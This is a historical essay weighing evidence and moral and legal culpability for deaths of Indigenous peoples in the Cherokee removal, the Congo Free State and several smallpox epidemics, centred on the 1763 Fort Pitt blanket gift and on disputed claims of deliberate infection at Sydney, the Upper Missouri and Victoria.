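In 1830 Congress authorised President Andrew Jackson to move eastern Native nations west of the Mississippi. Five years later a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up their homeland, although their elected government rejected it and most of the nation protested. In May 1838 General Winfield Scott's soldiers began driving about 16,000 Cherokee from their homes into camps.

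About 2,800 people left by river in June, in extreme heat and drought, and many fell ill. Scott postponed the rest of the removal until autumn at the request of Cherokee leaders. But most of the others spent the summer in the camps, where dysentery, measles and whooping cough spread. They then travelled west under their own leaders, and the last parties arrived in March 1839.

No official counted all the Cherokee who died because of their removal. The usual figure of 4,000 is an estimate by Elizur Butler, a missionary doctor who travelled with them. In 1984 the demographer Russell Thornton estimated that the Cherokee lost more than 8,000 people, but his figure includes children who would have been born had the removal not happened.

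The government had plenty of warning that removal could be deadly. Cold, hunger and cholera had killed large numbers of Choctaw during their removal in the early 1830s, and many Creeks had died during theirs in 1836 and 1837. In 1834 an army lieutenant had reported that 81 people, many of them young children, had died in a single party of Cherokee. Officials also knew something about preventing disease, since Congress had paid for smallpox vaccination among Native people in 1832.

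President Martin Van Buren, Jackson's successor, could have refused to enforce a treaty that most Cherokee rejected. He proposed delaying the removal by up to two years, but gave way when the governor of Georgia objected. Even if the removal went ahead, the army could have left people in their houses until the autumn, with their own crops and wells, instead of holding them in camps. Scott's decision to suspend travel shows that officials could respond to deaths, although it only delayed the removal.

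The government gained nothing from the deaths themselves, because Georgia would have had the land, including its goldfields, even if every Cherokee had survived. The deaths also did the government little harm. In December 1838, while most of the Cherokee parties were still on the road, Van Buren told Congress that the removal measures had had "the happiest effects".

Jackson's and Van Buren's officials knew that some people would die, because people had died in every large removal before. It is less clear that they were practically certain thousands would die, but they can firmly be judged reckless about deaths on that scale. The evidence does not show that Van Buren wanted the Cherokee dead. Scott was probably less indifferent than Van Buren, since he stopped the summer journeys, but he was still responsible for the camps.

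### The Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo as his own possession from 1885 to 1908. When rubber prices rose in the 1890s, his officials and the companies he licensed forced villagers to collect rubber from wild vines. Soldiers held women hostage until the men delivered their quota, and shot people in villages that resisted. Men who spent weeks in the forest could not hunt or clear fields. Others fled and went hungry. Sleeping sickness and smallpox spread among people who were already weak.

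In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Adam Hochschild accepts estimates that the Congo's population fell by about half, or roughly ten million people, between 1880 and 1920. This figure includes a fall in births as well as deaths. Nobody took a census at the start, and some demographers put the loss much lower. Hochschild writes that the killing was of genocidal proportions but "was not, strictly speaking, a genocide", because Leopold wanted labour and was not trying to eliminate a particular ethnic group.

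Leopold's officials had far less excuse for medical ignorance than the friars in California, because doctors by then understood that microbes cause disease. In 1903, while his agents were still starving hostages, Leopold invited specialists from the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine to study sleeping sickness.

Many people had told King Leopold II about the violence in the Congo. George Washington Williams, an American historian who had visited, published an open letter to him in 1890, and missionaries described the rubber system in the following years. In 1896 Leopold appointed a commission to protect Africans, but its members were missionaries who mostly lived far from the rubber districts, and it achieved almost nothing. The British consul Roger Casement reported on the abuses in 1904. Leopold then sent his own commission of inquiry, which confirmed the main charges in 1905.

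Instead of forcing people to collect rubber, traders could have paid enough to make them willing to do it, and left them time to grow food. That would have reduced the profits. Hochschild, following the Belgian historian Jules Marchal, puts Leopold's personal share at 220 million francs. Leopold issued reforms in 1906, but forced labour continued, and he gave up the colony in 1908 only under heavy public pressure. He had most of its archives burned before handing it over.

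The colonisers' degree of culpability differed among these deaths. Officers who shot villagers to frighten others into working killed on purpose, because the deaths were a means of getting rubber. Those who left hostages without food for weeks knew that some would starve. Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge for deaths from epidemics among people who had fled or were exhausted.

Leopold never visited the Congo, so what he knew about it depended on the reports that reached him. He certainly knew from 1905 that the system was killing people, because his own commission had told him. He probably knew by 1896, when he felt it necessary to appoint the first commission. What he knew before then is uncertain, partly because he burned the files.

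## The smallpox blankets at Fort Pitt in 1763

Men at Fort Pitt, a British post where Pittsburgh now stands, recorded what they were trying to do with two blankets and a handkerchief, but nobody can say whether anyone died as a result. For Hispaniola, the California missions and the Congo, by contrast, historians know that a great many people died and have to work out what the men in charge intended.

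In May 1763 a loose alliance of Native nations, inspired by the Ottawa leader Pontiac, began attacking British posts around the Great Lakes and in the Ohio country. Delaware (Lenape), Shawnee and Mingo fighters laid siege to Fort Pitt on 29 May. Captain Simeon Ecuyer, a Swiss officer in British service, commanded the fort, and William Trent, a trader and land speculator, led its militia. The historian Elizabeth Fenn set out the surviving documents in *Biological Warfare in Eighteenth-Century North America* (2000). People who argue about these documents often fail to separate three questions: whether anyone tried to infect the besiegers, who ordered or approved it, and whether anybody died as a result.

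### The gift and the invoice

On 16 June Ecuyer wrote to his superior, Colonel Henry Bouquet, in Philadelphia. He reported that the fort was so crowded he feared disease, that smallpox had already broken out, and that he had built a hospital under the bridge for the patients. The garrison therefore had infectious material, and Ecuyer knew enough about smallpox to isolate the sick.

A week later, around midnight on 23 June, two Delaware envoys, the leading warrior Turtle's Heart and the chief Mamaltee, asked for a meeting. According to *William Trent's Journal, 1763*, they said the next day that a large force was coming, but that "out of regard to us" they had persuaded six nations to hold off while the British left. Ecuyer thanked them but refused to leave. He said that three armies were on the way and told the envoys to take care of their women and children.

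The envoys then asked for food and liquor for the journey home. "Out of our regard to them", Trent wrote, apparently mocking the envoys' own phrase, the garrison also gave them "two Blankets and a Handkerchief out of the Small Pox Hospital". He added, "I hope it will have the desired effect."

Trent did not write down what effect he desired, but his firm's invoice leaves little doubt. Levy, Trent and Company charged the army £2 13s. 6d. to replace two blankets and two handkerchiefs, one silk and one linen, "taken from people in the Hospital to Convey the Smallpox to the Indians". The firm submitted the account in August but listed the items under June. Ecuyer certified that the garrison had used them for the stated purpose.

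The invoice shows that someone at the fort tried to infect the envoys or their people, and that both Trent and Ecuyer knew it. Trent mentions one handkerchief and the invoice lists two, but the difference is not important.

The journal entry must date from 24 June, because Alexander McKee, the trader who spoke with the envoys, dated his report of the speeches to 24 and 25 June. An online excerpt, *Journal of William Trent, 1763*, gives the date as 24 May, which would put the gift before the siege began. An 1892 edition named Ecuyer as the journal's author, which would make the hope his, but the writer refers to "the Commanding Officer" in the third person and later records that an arrow hit Captain Ecuyer in the leg.

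### What Amherst and Bouquet added

General Jeffery Amherst, the British commander in chief in North America, was in New York. Bouquet wrote to him on 23 June that smallpox had broken out at the fort. In an undated note, apparently a postscript to a letter of 7 July, Amherst asked whether it could not "be contrived to Send the Small Pox among those Disaffected Tribes of Indians".

The envoys had left with the blankets thirteen days earlier. Amherst also cannot have ordered the gift in response to Bouquet's news, because Bouquet wrote his letter in Philadelphia only the day before the envoys received the blankets.

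The date of Amherst's note therefore matters. The editors of Bouquet's papers tentatively dated it to 4 May, which would put Amherst's suggestion seven weeks before the gift. Fenn rejects that date, and the letters that followed the note support her because they read as a continuous exchange about the same proposal.

On 13 July Bouquet replied, also in a postscript, that he would try to "inocculate" the Indians, plainly meaning infect them, with blankets "that may fall in their hands", while taking care not to catch the disease himself. (*Jeffery Amherst and Henry Bouquet on using Smallpox as a Weapon*, a set of transcripts, has slightly different wording but the same meaning.) He also wished the army could hunt Indians with dogs. Amherst answered on 16 July that Bouquet would do well to try the blankets, and any other method "that can Serve to Extirpate this Execrable Race". He would have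 liked to use dogs too, but England was too far away to send them.

These letters prove that Amherst proposed spreading smallpox, that Bouquet agreed to try, and that Amherst approved, but not that Bouquet did it. Peter d'Errico's *Jeffrey Amherst and Smallpox Blankets* quotes Bouquet's promise of 26 July that "all your Directions will be observed". The fuller transcription on a blog, *Fort Pitt & Biological Warfare*, makes this look like a general acknowledgement, because Bouquet was replying to several letters and enclosures at once and mentioned a signal for Indian messengers in the same sentence. He reached Fort Pitt on 10 August, after most of the besiegers had left, and no known document records a second attempt.

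### Who was responsible for the gift

The best evidence that Ecuyer ordered the gift comes from General Thomas Gage, who replaced Amherst as commander in chief later that year. Gage approved the invoice, noting that the commanding officer had ordered the articles "for the use of the Service", and told Bouquet to have it paid. Gage had not been at the fort and may have relied on Ecuyer's certificate. But Ecuyer led the talks and signed for the blankets, so he was at least a willing participant. Trent may have thought of the plan or carried it out, since he wrote "we" and his firm supplied the replacements.

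Fenn allows that Amherst might have sent an earlier written or spoken order of which no record survives. She thinks it more likely that two groups of officers independently had the same idea after hearing of the same outbreak. ExplorePAHistory's *Chapter Four* also describes Ecuyer and Trent as acting without orders from Amherst or Bouquet.

Gage did not cause the gift, though he approved the expense afterwards, which shows that he was willing to pay for such a thing. As far as anyone can tell, Amherst did not cause it either, but he is guilty of proposing the same thing two weeks later. Many accounts get this wrong. The National Library of Medicine's *1763–64*, an entry in an official American timeline, describes the gift as sanctioned by Amherst and Gage. *Osler and the Infected Letter*, a medical article, states that Amherst ordered a delivery to the Ottawa, although the envoys were Delawares.

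### Fenn and Ranlet on whether it worked

Smallpox was certainly present among the nations around Fort Pitt. In April 1764 Gershom Hicks, whom the Shawnee and Delaware had held captive since the previous May, told the garrison that the disease had been raging "since last spring". He thought it had killed 30 or 40 Mingos, the same number of Delawares and some Shawnees. That September a colonel in Virginia wrote that the Shawnees were dying of it very fast. In 1765 the Delaware leader Killbuck reported that, more than a year earlier, sickness had killed 149 Shawnee men in three months, besides women and children. He said many more had died of smallpox the following summer.

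Fenn finds the timing uncanny and the circumstantial evidence suggestive, but she does not conclude that the blankets caused the epidemic. John M'Cullough, a fifteen-year-old captive, said smallpox took hold after a raid on infected settlers on the Juniata River in central Pennsylvania. The epidemic may have had several sources.

Hicks's phrase "since last spring" could also mean that smallpox was in the villages before 24 June, as the historian Bernhard Knollenberg argued in 1954. Fenn replies that Hicks was speaking loosely, and that people in the hills of western Pennsylvania might well have counted June as spring. Hicks retracted much of his testimony five days after giving it, under pressure from officers at the fort, but the retraction concerned the Indians' plans for war and apparently did not mention smallpox. Fenn quotes Killbuck as naming smallpox only for the second wave of deaths,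 so the 149 men may have died of something else.

Philip Ranlet's article *The British, the Indians, and smallpox* (2000) is more sceptical than Fenn's, which was published the same year. Patrick Kiger (2018), in *Did Colonists Give Infected Blankets to Native Americans as Biological Warfare?*, quotes Ranlet as saying there is no evidence that the scheme worked. Ranlet thinks the infection on the blankets was too old to be dangerous. He also says that smallpox had reached the fort from the Indians, so anyone among them who could catch it already had. He thinks Trent would have boasted in his journal if the plan had succeeded.

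Trent's silence is weak evidence because he was inside a besieged fort and could not see who was ill in villages several days' travel away. His journal, as printed, also breaks off in October 1763, six months before Hicks arrived with his report.

Ranlet's argument about earlier smallpox is stronger. The disease had spread through Native nations allied with the French in 1755–56 and again in 1757–58, leaving the survivors immune. If it had also reached the Ohio villages in the spring of 1763, some of the people who touched the blankets could not have caught it. But he overstates this by claiming that everyone susceptible had already had it, because people were still dying of smallpox in the autumn of 1764.

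### How long smallpox survives on cloth

Much of the laboratory evidence about whether the blankets were still infectious comes from the twentieth century. McCollum, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Poxvirus Viability and Signatures in Historical Relics*, collected the experiments. Their figures include the following:

| Material from smallpox patients | Conditions | Longest time after which researchers found live virus |
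|---|---|---|
| Scabs in raw cotton | Room temperature, indirect light | 530 days |
| Scabs in raw cotton | 30°C, dark, moderate to high humidity | 60 to 70 days |
| Loose scabs | 35°C, humid | 21 days |
| Blister fluid dried on glass | Room temperature, dark | 84 days |
| Blister fluid dried on glass | Room temperature, daylight | 35 days |
| Blister fluid dried on glass | Direct sunlight | Less than an hour |

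A later review, *How long can nosocomial pathogens survive on textiles?*, also reports that the virus survived for eighteen months on cotton at room temperature, though this figure may come from the same experiment.

These results make Ranlet's first doubt hard to sustain. According to the invoice, the garrison took the items from people in the hospital. Ecuyer had reported building that hospital only eight days before the gift, so patients had probably used the blankets within the previous week or two. Virus in scabs could easily have survived that long, even in a hot June, unless somebody left the blankets in the sun.

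But a virus can survive on a blanket without infecting the person who carries it. McCollum and colleagues found little evidence that contaminated objects often spread smallpox. Milton (2012), in *What was the primary mode of smallpox transmission?*, reports that a few outbreaks began among laundry workers who handled patients' bedding, but that investigators rarely traced cases to objects during the campaign to eradicate the disease. He thinks people mostly caught smallpox by breathing very fine particles deep into their lungs. Scabs contain plenty of virus, but in pieces too large to travel that deep, and fine particles stick to cloth, though shaking out a sheet can still put some virus into the air.

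The plan could have worked, but blankets were a poor way to spread smallpox. Meeting a patient face to face would have been much more likely to pass on the disease.

### What became of the envoys

Turtle's Heart and Mamaltee, the two men who took the blankets on 24 June, came back across the river on 22 July with two other Delawares to talk to the garrison. Someone infected that day in June would normally have developed a fever around 6 July and a rash a few days later, and would have been losing the last scabs towards the end of the month. Trent's journal does not mention illness or fresh scars. Turtle's Heart was still alive in 1768, when he represented the Delawares at the Treaty of Fort Stanwix.

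The two men most obviously at risk seem to have escaped infection, perhaps because they were already immune, gave the blankets away, or were lucky. Their survival doesn't rule out infection among their relatives.

The besiegers showed no sign of having weakened either. They fired on the fort for five days from 28 July, then left to fight Bouquet's column, which beat them at Bushy Run on 5 and 6 August. The Fort Pitt Museum concludes in its display that the tactic had no immediate effect on the siege. When Glen Retief asked about the display for Daily Maverick's *Weaponised smallpox* (2026), the museum replied that it planned to research the subject further and to include the perspective of Native nations that once lived in the area. Their testimony could add details missing from the garrison's papers, such as where the blankets went.

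The blankets may have added some cases to an epidemic that had other sources, or they may have infected nobody. Paul Kelton told Kiger that we can't be sure, because smallpox was already circulating and people could have caught it in other ways.

### To break a siege or to destroy a people

Ecuyer and Trent had an obvious military reason for what they did. Their enemies surrounded them, and they had fewer supplies than they claimed. When Ecuyer told Delaware chiefs in late July that he had provisions for three years, Trent wrote in his journal that he wished they had enough for three months.

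Smallpox was a slow weapon for breaking a siege, since an infected person feels well for about twelve days. It was also likely to infect noncombatants, because the envoys were going home to the women and children Ecuyer had just mentioned. He and Trent must have known that an outbreak would not be limited to the warriors. Fenn puts the death rate from naturally caught smallpox at 20 to 30 percent, so an epidemic large enough to disable the warriors would also have killed many of their family members.

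The two men might have said that they wanted people sick rather than dead. This excuse raises the problem of closeness again, and it is no better than the trapped explorers' excuse. It hardly matters on McMahan's version of double effect, because the men meant to give people a disease that they knew was often fatal.

None of this proves special intent. A wish to save the fort could reasonably explain everything Ecuyer and Trent are known to have done, so the claim of genocide would fail the only-reasonable-inference test. Even under a lower standard, a historian would need some evidence that they wanted the Delawares gone as a people, and neither the journal entry nor the invoice provides any.

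Amherst, by contrast, was safe in New York, and his language went well beyond what defending one fort required. On 7 July he wrote of reducing the "disaffected tribes", which could mean defeating them in war, but by 16 July his target was a "race". In August he wrote that even "Total Extirpation" would hardly atone for what the Indians had done. Three weeks later he warned that if they carried matters further, the British would put "a most Effectual Stop to their very being".

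d'Errico argues that such phrases show genocidal intent, and that Amherst reserved them for Indians. Amherst had been fighting the French for years, yet he governed conquered Canada mildly and let its people keep French law. This is close to the comparison that a test for indifference needs, with one commander and two enemies in the same war. It shows hostility rather than indifference, because Amherst wanted these people harmed.

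It is less certain that Amherst had decided to destroy them. "Extirpate" could mean killing people or driving them out of a place, and Bouquet wrote of using dogs to "extirpate or remove" the Indians, as though either would do. Amherst told another correspondent that he did not care how soon they moved away, provided they were punished first. The warning in August was conditional, like Jefferson's in 1807, but that does not rule out intent. If Amherst meant the letter of 16 July literally, he had special intent on that day. He probably would have welcomed the destruction of the nations at war with Britain, but the letters are weaker evidence that he had adopted it as a policy.

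### Did the rules of war forbid it?

European writers on the law of war had long condemned poison. Hugo Grotius in 1625 and Emmerich de Vattel in 1758 both ruled out poisoned weapons and the poisoning of wells. Fenn thinks it nearly inconceivable that they would have made an exception for contagious disease, since nobody at the time could clearly distinguish poisons from infections.

But she argues that these rules also left a large gap. Many Europeans held that they did not protect rebels, enemies who broke the rules, or peoples they considered savage. Vattel wrote that nations could unite to punish and even exterminate savage peoples, and gave the Turks and Mongols as his example. British officers in 1763 could apply more than one of these exceptions to the Delawares. Trent's journal opens with the killing of a colonel and four other people, including two women and a child, at a settlement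 about 25 miles away.

Kelton disagrees about the moral standards of the period, arguing that spreading smallpox violated civilised notions of war even then, because the disease killed women and children as readily as soldiers. Some evidence supports him. When deserters told George Washington in 1775 that the British meant to infect his army, he could hardly believe it at first. Two years later a British officer, Robert Donkin, suggested in a footnote to his book that soldiers should shoot arrows dipped in smallpox at the American rebels, but somebody cut the footnote out of almost every copy.

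Fenn and Kelton may both be right, since the people most shocked by the idea were thinking of white victims. Nobody at Fort Pitt seems to have thought that the gift needed hiding. Trent's firm stated the purpose on a bill, Ecuyer signed it and Gage had it paid. If they had believed it was a crime, they would probably have listed the two blankets without saying what they were for.

Their confidence doesn't excuse them. It shows that they did not think they were breaking a rule, but not what their purpose was. They knew that smallpox kills and that the envoys had come to talk. An exception that lets a commander decide which peoples are too savage to protect also serves the commander's own interests.

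### An attempt that may have failed

Ecuyer and Trent may be in the position Official A would have been in if everyone in the fever valley had survived. Criminal law deals with such people through the crime of attempt. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who does something he believes will kill someone is guilty of attempted murder even if it could not have worked, for example because the poison he used had lost its strength. So it would not help Ecuyer if the virus on the blankets was dead, or if both envoys were immune because they had survived smallpox as boys.

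Murder requires a death that the accused caused, so to convict Ecuyer, a prosecutor would have to name or at least describe someone who caught smallpox from the blankets and died. No document makes this possible, and because there were several sources of infection in the region, probably none ever will.

The Genocide Convention makes a similar distinction. Article III covers attempt and conspiracy as well as genocide itself, and conspiracy requires only an agreement to commit the crime. If Amherst and Bouquet both meant to destroy a people, their exchange in July would best fit conspiracy, even if Bouquet never distributed any blankets. A wish alone would not be enough. In 1752 the acting governor of French Canada, Charles Le Moyne de Longueuil, wrote that an outbreak of smallpox among the Ohio nations would be as good as an army, but as far as anyone knows he did nothing to cause one. Amherst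 went further by proposing a method to a subordinate, and Ecuyer and Trent actually used one.

On Alexander and Ferzan's view, whether the attempt succeeded makes no difference to what Ecuyer and Trent deserve. Most people think killers deserve more blame than those who try to kill and fail. But even on that view, the attempt at Fort Pitt was a very serious wrong, because the garrison used a gift to envoys to try to spread a disease that would kill children.

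Even if the blankets caused every smallpox death that Hicks reported, which is very unlikely, they killed perhaps a hundred people. Thousands died as a result of Cherokee removal, for which no official is known to have written anything like Trent's invoice. Kelton warns against dwelling on the blankets for this reason. He thinks British forces made Native people far more vulnerable to disease by burning their homes and cutting down their corn than by anything they did with infected cloth. The officers who ordered those campaigns also acted deliberately, but they meant to drive people out, and the records seldom show whether they thought about what smallpox would do to hungry refugees.

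## Other accusations of deliberate infection: Sydney, the Upper Missouri and Victoria

Historians can document the gift of blankets at Fort Pitt with a journal, an invoice and the commanding officer's signature. They have no comparable evidence for three later epidemics that people have also blamed on deliberate infection, though each killed far more people than the blankets could have.

### Sydney, 1789

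The First Fleet brought convicts and marines from Britain to found a colony in New South Wales in January 1788. Australian Geographic's *Defining Moments in Australian History* (2025) dates the outbreak of smallpox among the local Aboriginal people to April 1789. Colonists took Arabanoo, an Aboriginal man they had kidnapped on New Year's Eve, to the harbour to look for his friends. Arabanoo found nobody alive and cried out, "All dead! All dead!", according to David Collins, an official quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Smallpox scabs that British doctors used to inoculate patients may have introduced*. Arabanoo caught the disease too and died in May.

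According to Western Sydney University's *How the kidnapping of a First Nations man on New Year’s Eve*, the epidemic killed more than half the Aboriginal people of the Sydney Basin. A modelling study described in Flinders University's *Modelling reveals Sydney’s 1789 smallpox outbreak killed up to 220,000 Indigenous Australians* gives a much larger toll of up to 220,000. That is nearly three quarters of the 300,000 people Moses takes to have lived in Australia in 1788, so the model presumably starts from a larger population.

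The colony's surgeons had brought smallpox matter in bottles for inoculation. Watkin Tench, a marine officer, mentioned the bottles in his account of the colony but called the idea that they had caused the outbreak "a supposition so wild as to be unworthy of consideration". He also wrote that none of the colonists had had smallpox since the ships left the Cape of Good Hope seventeen months earlier.

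Christopher Warren, an independent researcher, thinks marines used the bottled matter as a weapon. They were outnumbered and, he argues, short of ammunition. Australian Frontier Conflicts' *1789 epidemic killed half Sydney's first people in 1789* (2021) names Craig Mear as another researcher who believes the colony used smallpox as a military strategy. Warren's account gives the marines a motive and a means, but nobody has found an order, a confession or a witness.

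The virus may not have survived long enough to cause the outbreak. *Smallpox and Cowpox under the Southern Cross* suggests that the surgeons obtained their smallpox matter in Cape Town, which the Fleet left about 520 days before the outbreak. In the experiments that McCollum and colleagues collected, virus in scabs lasted about that long at best, and far less in warm, humid air. It is therefore just possible that the bottles were still infectious, but only if somebody had kept them cool.

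Even if the disease came from the bottles, it may have escaped by accident. A surgeon may have inoculated somebody, or a thief may have opened a bottle hoping for something to drink. Western Sydney University's article favours deliberate release and suggests that the epidemic began during Arabanoo's kidnapping. But fifteen weeks passed between the kidnapping and the first reports of smallpox. That is long enough for about seven rounds of infection, yet the colonists noticed none. Arabanoo stayed well until after the outbreak had begun.

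The historian Judy Campbell argued in *Invisible Invaders* (2002) that Macassan fishermen, not the British, brought the disease. They came from what is now Indonesia to gather sea cucumbers on the north coast, and she thought the disease spread south from one Aboriginal people to the next. This is possible, but the disease would have had to cross some 3,000 kilometres of sparsely populated country and reach Sydney just after the British did.

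John Carmody, a medical academic, doubts that the disease was smallpox. According to Wikipedia's *Smallpox*, he argues that it spread so fast that it was more likely to be chickenpox, which is more infectious and which surgeons often confused with smallpox. But chickenpox seldom kills on this scale. The colony's own young children also seem not to have caught the disease, which is odd if it was smallpox and even odder if it was the more infectious chickenpox.

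New evidence could rule out some of these explanations:

| Possible discovery | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Smallpox DNA in a skeleton securely dated to 1789 | Carmody is wrong about chickenpox |
| A close match with smallpox from Indonesia, or signs of an earlier epidemic in the north | Campbell is probably right |
| A close match with smallpox from Britain or the Cape | The disease probably came with the Fleet |
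| A letter or a surgeon's record describing what happened to the bottles | Whether the release was deliberate or accidental |

Researchers have recovered smallpox DNA from much older skeletons, so the first three discoveries are conceivable if Aboriginal communities agree to the tests. But DNA cannot show why somebody opened a bottle. Deliberate release is a serious possibility, but nobody has shown that it is more likely than an accident.

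### The steamboat on the Upper Missouri

In the spring of 1837 the *St. Peter's*, a steamboat owned by a St. Louis fur company, set out on its yearly trip up the Missouri River. A man on board soon fell ill. According to Brown (2006), in *Did the U.S. Army Distribute Smallpox Blankets to Indians?*, a federal Indian agent named William Fulkerson asked the captain, Bernard Pratte, to put the sick man off the boat. Pratte refused. Within days the man clearly had smallpox, and Pratte continued upriver for more than six weeks. On 19 June he reached Fort Clark, a trading post beside a Mandan village in what is now North Dakota, and many of his passengers went to a party in the village that night.

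The first Mandan died on 14 July. There had been perhaps 1,600 to 2,000 Mandan in June, and by October, according to the demographer Russell Thornton, there were 138. The disease also killed a large share of the neighbouring Hidatsa and Arikara, and then spread across the northern plains.

Pratte had no reason to want these people dead, because his company depended on the furs they sold. Jacob Halsey, a trader who caught smallpox on the boat, complained afterwards that "our most profitable Indians have died". North Dakota Studies' *Smallpox Epidemic of 1837* records that Francis Chardon, who ran Fort Clark, lost his younger son.

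Pratte was reckless, because he knew he was carrying smallpox and everyone in his trade knew what it did to Native people. Clyde Dollar, a historian of the epidemic, was too generous to him in concluding in 1977 that the evidence no longer allowed anyone to assign responsibility. Pratte did have reasons to go on. The people upriver were expecting their goods and might have attacked his traders if none came, and the river would soon have been too low for a second boat. But Hiram Chittenden, who set out some of these difficulties in a 1902 history of the fur trade, thought the company should have unloaded the goods, fumigated them and sent them on in smaller boats.

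### Ward Churchill's blankets

In several essays published between 1994 and 2003, Ward Churchill, then a professor of ethnic studies at the University of Colorado, accused the US Army of giving the Mandan blankets from a military smallpox infirmary in St. Louis. In some versions, army doctors then told the sick to scatter to other villages, while vaccine meant for them sat in a storeroom. In 1994 he put the number of dead at 125,000 or more, and by 2003 he was suggesting it might have been 400,000.

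The sociologist Thomas Brown checked these claims against Churchill's sources. Fort Clark belonged to the fur company and had no soldiers or doctor, and the nearest troops were more than 800 miles away. Fulkerson, the only federal employee who met the Mandan that summer, had complained that he had no presents to give them. At Fort Union, further upriver, the traders had no vaccine and tried to make their own from Halsey's sores. Churchill cited Thornton for the story of the blankets, but it does not appear in Thornton's book, and Thornton told a reporter, "The history is bad enough—there's no need to embellish it." By Brown's count, the book's figures for the dead total fewer than 25,000, though Thornton had no numbers for some peoples.

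A University of Colorado committee reached much the same conclusion about Churchill's sources in 2006. ICT's *Faculty committee supports sanctions against Churchill* reports that the committee found his citations directly contradicted the charge against the army. The committee did not find that he had invented the whole accusation, because some Native oral traditions also hold that white people spread the disease on purpose. But his essays did not cite those traditions, which do not all agree. Jefferson Smith, a spokesman for the Mandan and their neighbours, told Congress in 1949 that older people remembered a white man with smallpox whom a village had allowed to stay.

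The university dismissed Churchill in 2007. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) *Report on the Termination of Ward Churchill* traces the affair to public anger over an essay in which he had called victims of the attack on the World Trade Center "little Eichmanns". Cheyfitz recounts that the chancellor's review found the essay to be protected speech, but that the university then investigated allegations of research misconduct received during the review. The Colorado Conference of the AAUP's *Report on the Dismissal of Ward Churchill* disputes the committee's findings, including those on smallpox. The essay may well be why the university looked into his work, but that is not evidence that soldiers were at Fort Clark.

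### Where the vaccinators stopped

Five years before the epidemic, Congress had passed the Indian Vaccination Act, which provided $12,000 to vaccinate Native people on the frontier. Its supporters had mixed reasons. Settlers feared catching smallpox from their Native neighbours, according to the National Library of Medicine's *U.S. vaccinates Native peoples on the frontier against smallpox*, and the government was planning to move more than 70,000 people into country where the disease was raging. Pearson (2003), in *Lewis Cass and the Politics of Disease*, estimates that doctors vaccinated at least 38,745 people under the Act and a later grant.

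Congress let Lewis Cass, the secretary of war, choose which peoples to vaccinate. On 9 May 1832 he told John Dougherty, the agent on the Missouri, that no surgeon would go further upriver than the Mandan, "and I think not higher than the Aricaras", who lived further downriver. The doctors vaccinated peoples on the lower river and never reached either nation.

Historians disagree about Cass's reasons. Pearson points out that the peoples he included had treaties that suited the United States, whereas the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara had been accused of hostile acts in treaties of 1825. In 1826 Cass had also described the peoples of that region as beyond the reach of civilisation. Brown finds this unconvincing, since the 1825 treaties made peace and Cass's order did not rule out the Mandan. He thinks distance and money are better explanations, because vaccine spoiled easily and only one steamboat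 a year went that far.

Distance was a real obstacle in 1832, when the doctors started late and one ran out of vaccine. One of the doctors, Dr. Martin, offered to go back upriver by steamboat with a fresh supply. Prairie Public (2021) reports that Elbert Herring, the commissioner of Indian affairs, turned him down on 5 January 1833. Distance does not explain this refusal. Less than four weeks later, Cass sent Congress the official report on the programme (*Vaccination—Indians*).

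The money had not run out either. By then the government had spent $7,495.50 of the $12,000, and Henry Schoolcraft, an Indian agent, had used $800 of the fund to help pay for a survey of Chippewa land. At Pearson's average cost of 27 cents a person, the remaining $4,504.50 would have been enough to vaccinate more than 16,000 people. Even if reaching the Mandan had cost ten times as much per person, the money would have covered most of them.

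Pearson writes that Cass purposely excluded these nations, and his order supports her, at least for those living above the Mandan. But excluding them on purpose does not prove that he wanted them to die. Cass knew that smallpox was spreading on the plains, had a remedy and the money to pay for it, and gave it to the peoples who were useful to the government. This is good evidence of culpable indifference, though it would be stronger if we knew that he had heard of Martin's offer.

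The government did respond after the deaths. *Tribal Fever*, in Smithsonian Magazine, says that most officials in Washington seemed to shrug off Fulkerson's warning. However, Pearson found that a new commissioner sent money and vaccine within twenty days of receiving a full account in early 1838. Joshua Pilcher, another agent, then vaccinated about 3,000 people, mostly Sioux. The speed of this campaign suggests that officials could have done more for the Mandan before the deaths.

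### Victoria, 1862

On 12 March 1862 a steamship from San Francisco brought smallpox to Victoria, the capital of the British colony of Vancouver Island. More than 2,000 Indigenous people from further north sometimes camped near the town to trade and work. Lange (2003) writes in *Smallpox Epidemic of 1862 among Northwest Coast and Puget Sound Indians* that officials vaccinated as many white people as they could and very few Indigenous people. When people in the camps began to die, the authorities forced the residents to leave.

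They went home by canoe and carried the disease as far north as southern Alaska. The anthropologist Wilson Duff, in a passage reproduced in Blog Borg Collective's *Indians of British Columbia Smallpox, Census* (2015), estimated that it killed about a third of British Columbia's Indigenous people within two years.

Tom Swanky, a writer with degrees in law and political science, believes that land speculators deliberately imported smallpox because they wanted the land of the Nuxalk and Tsilhqot'in. *April 29 the true start of European colonialism in British Columbia* presents his case that they meant to spread the disease along the route of a road they hoped to build inland from Bella Coola, where these peoples lived. A party that included Francis Poole did bring smallpox to Bella Coola that summer. *The first smallpox journey of Francis Poole* cites a witness who reported that 1,500 of the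 2,000 people there were dead or dying after about 22 days, and contrasts this with natural epidemics, which build up slowly and commonly kill about 30 percent.

The high death rate does little to prove deliberate infection, because the Mandan lost over 90 percent of their people to an epidemic that nobody planned. More people die when nearly everyone in a village is ill at once, because few are left to fetch water. The speed of the deaths is harder to explain. Smallpox takes about twelve days to produce symptoms, so most of the victims must have caught it at almost the same time for so many to be dying by the twenty-second day. Perhaps somebody infected them deliberately, but people returning from Victoria may also have brought the disease earlier, or the witness's estimate may be wrong.

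The rest of Swanky's case relies heavily on who gained from the deaths, but people who profit from an epidemic did not necessarily start it. Coast, reviewing his third book, notes that it contains "a great deal of interpretation".

The dispute still matters in British Columbia, where most of the land is contested. The Maclean's article *How a smallpox epidemic forged modern British Columbia* recounts that the Supreme Court of Canada recognised the Tsilhqot'in people's title to 1,900 square kilometres in 2014. Four years later, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau exonerated six of their chiefs, whom the colonial authorities had hanged after a war in 1864. According to Watershed Sentinel's *The Smallpox War*, the chiefs believed that colonists were spreading smallpox on purpose. Their fear was reasonable after 1862, but the exoneration does not show that they were right.

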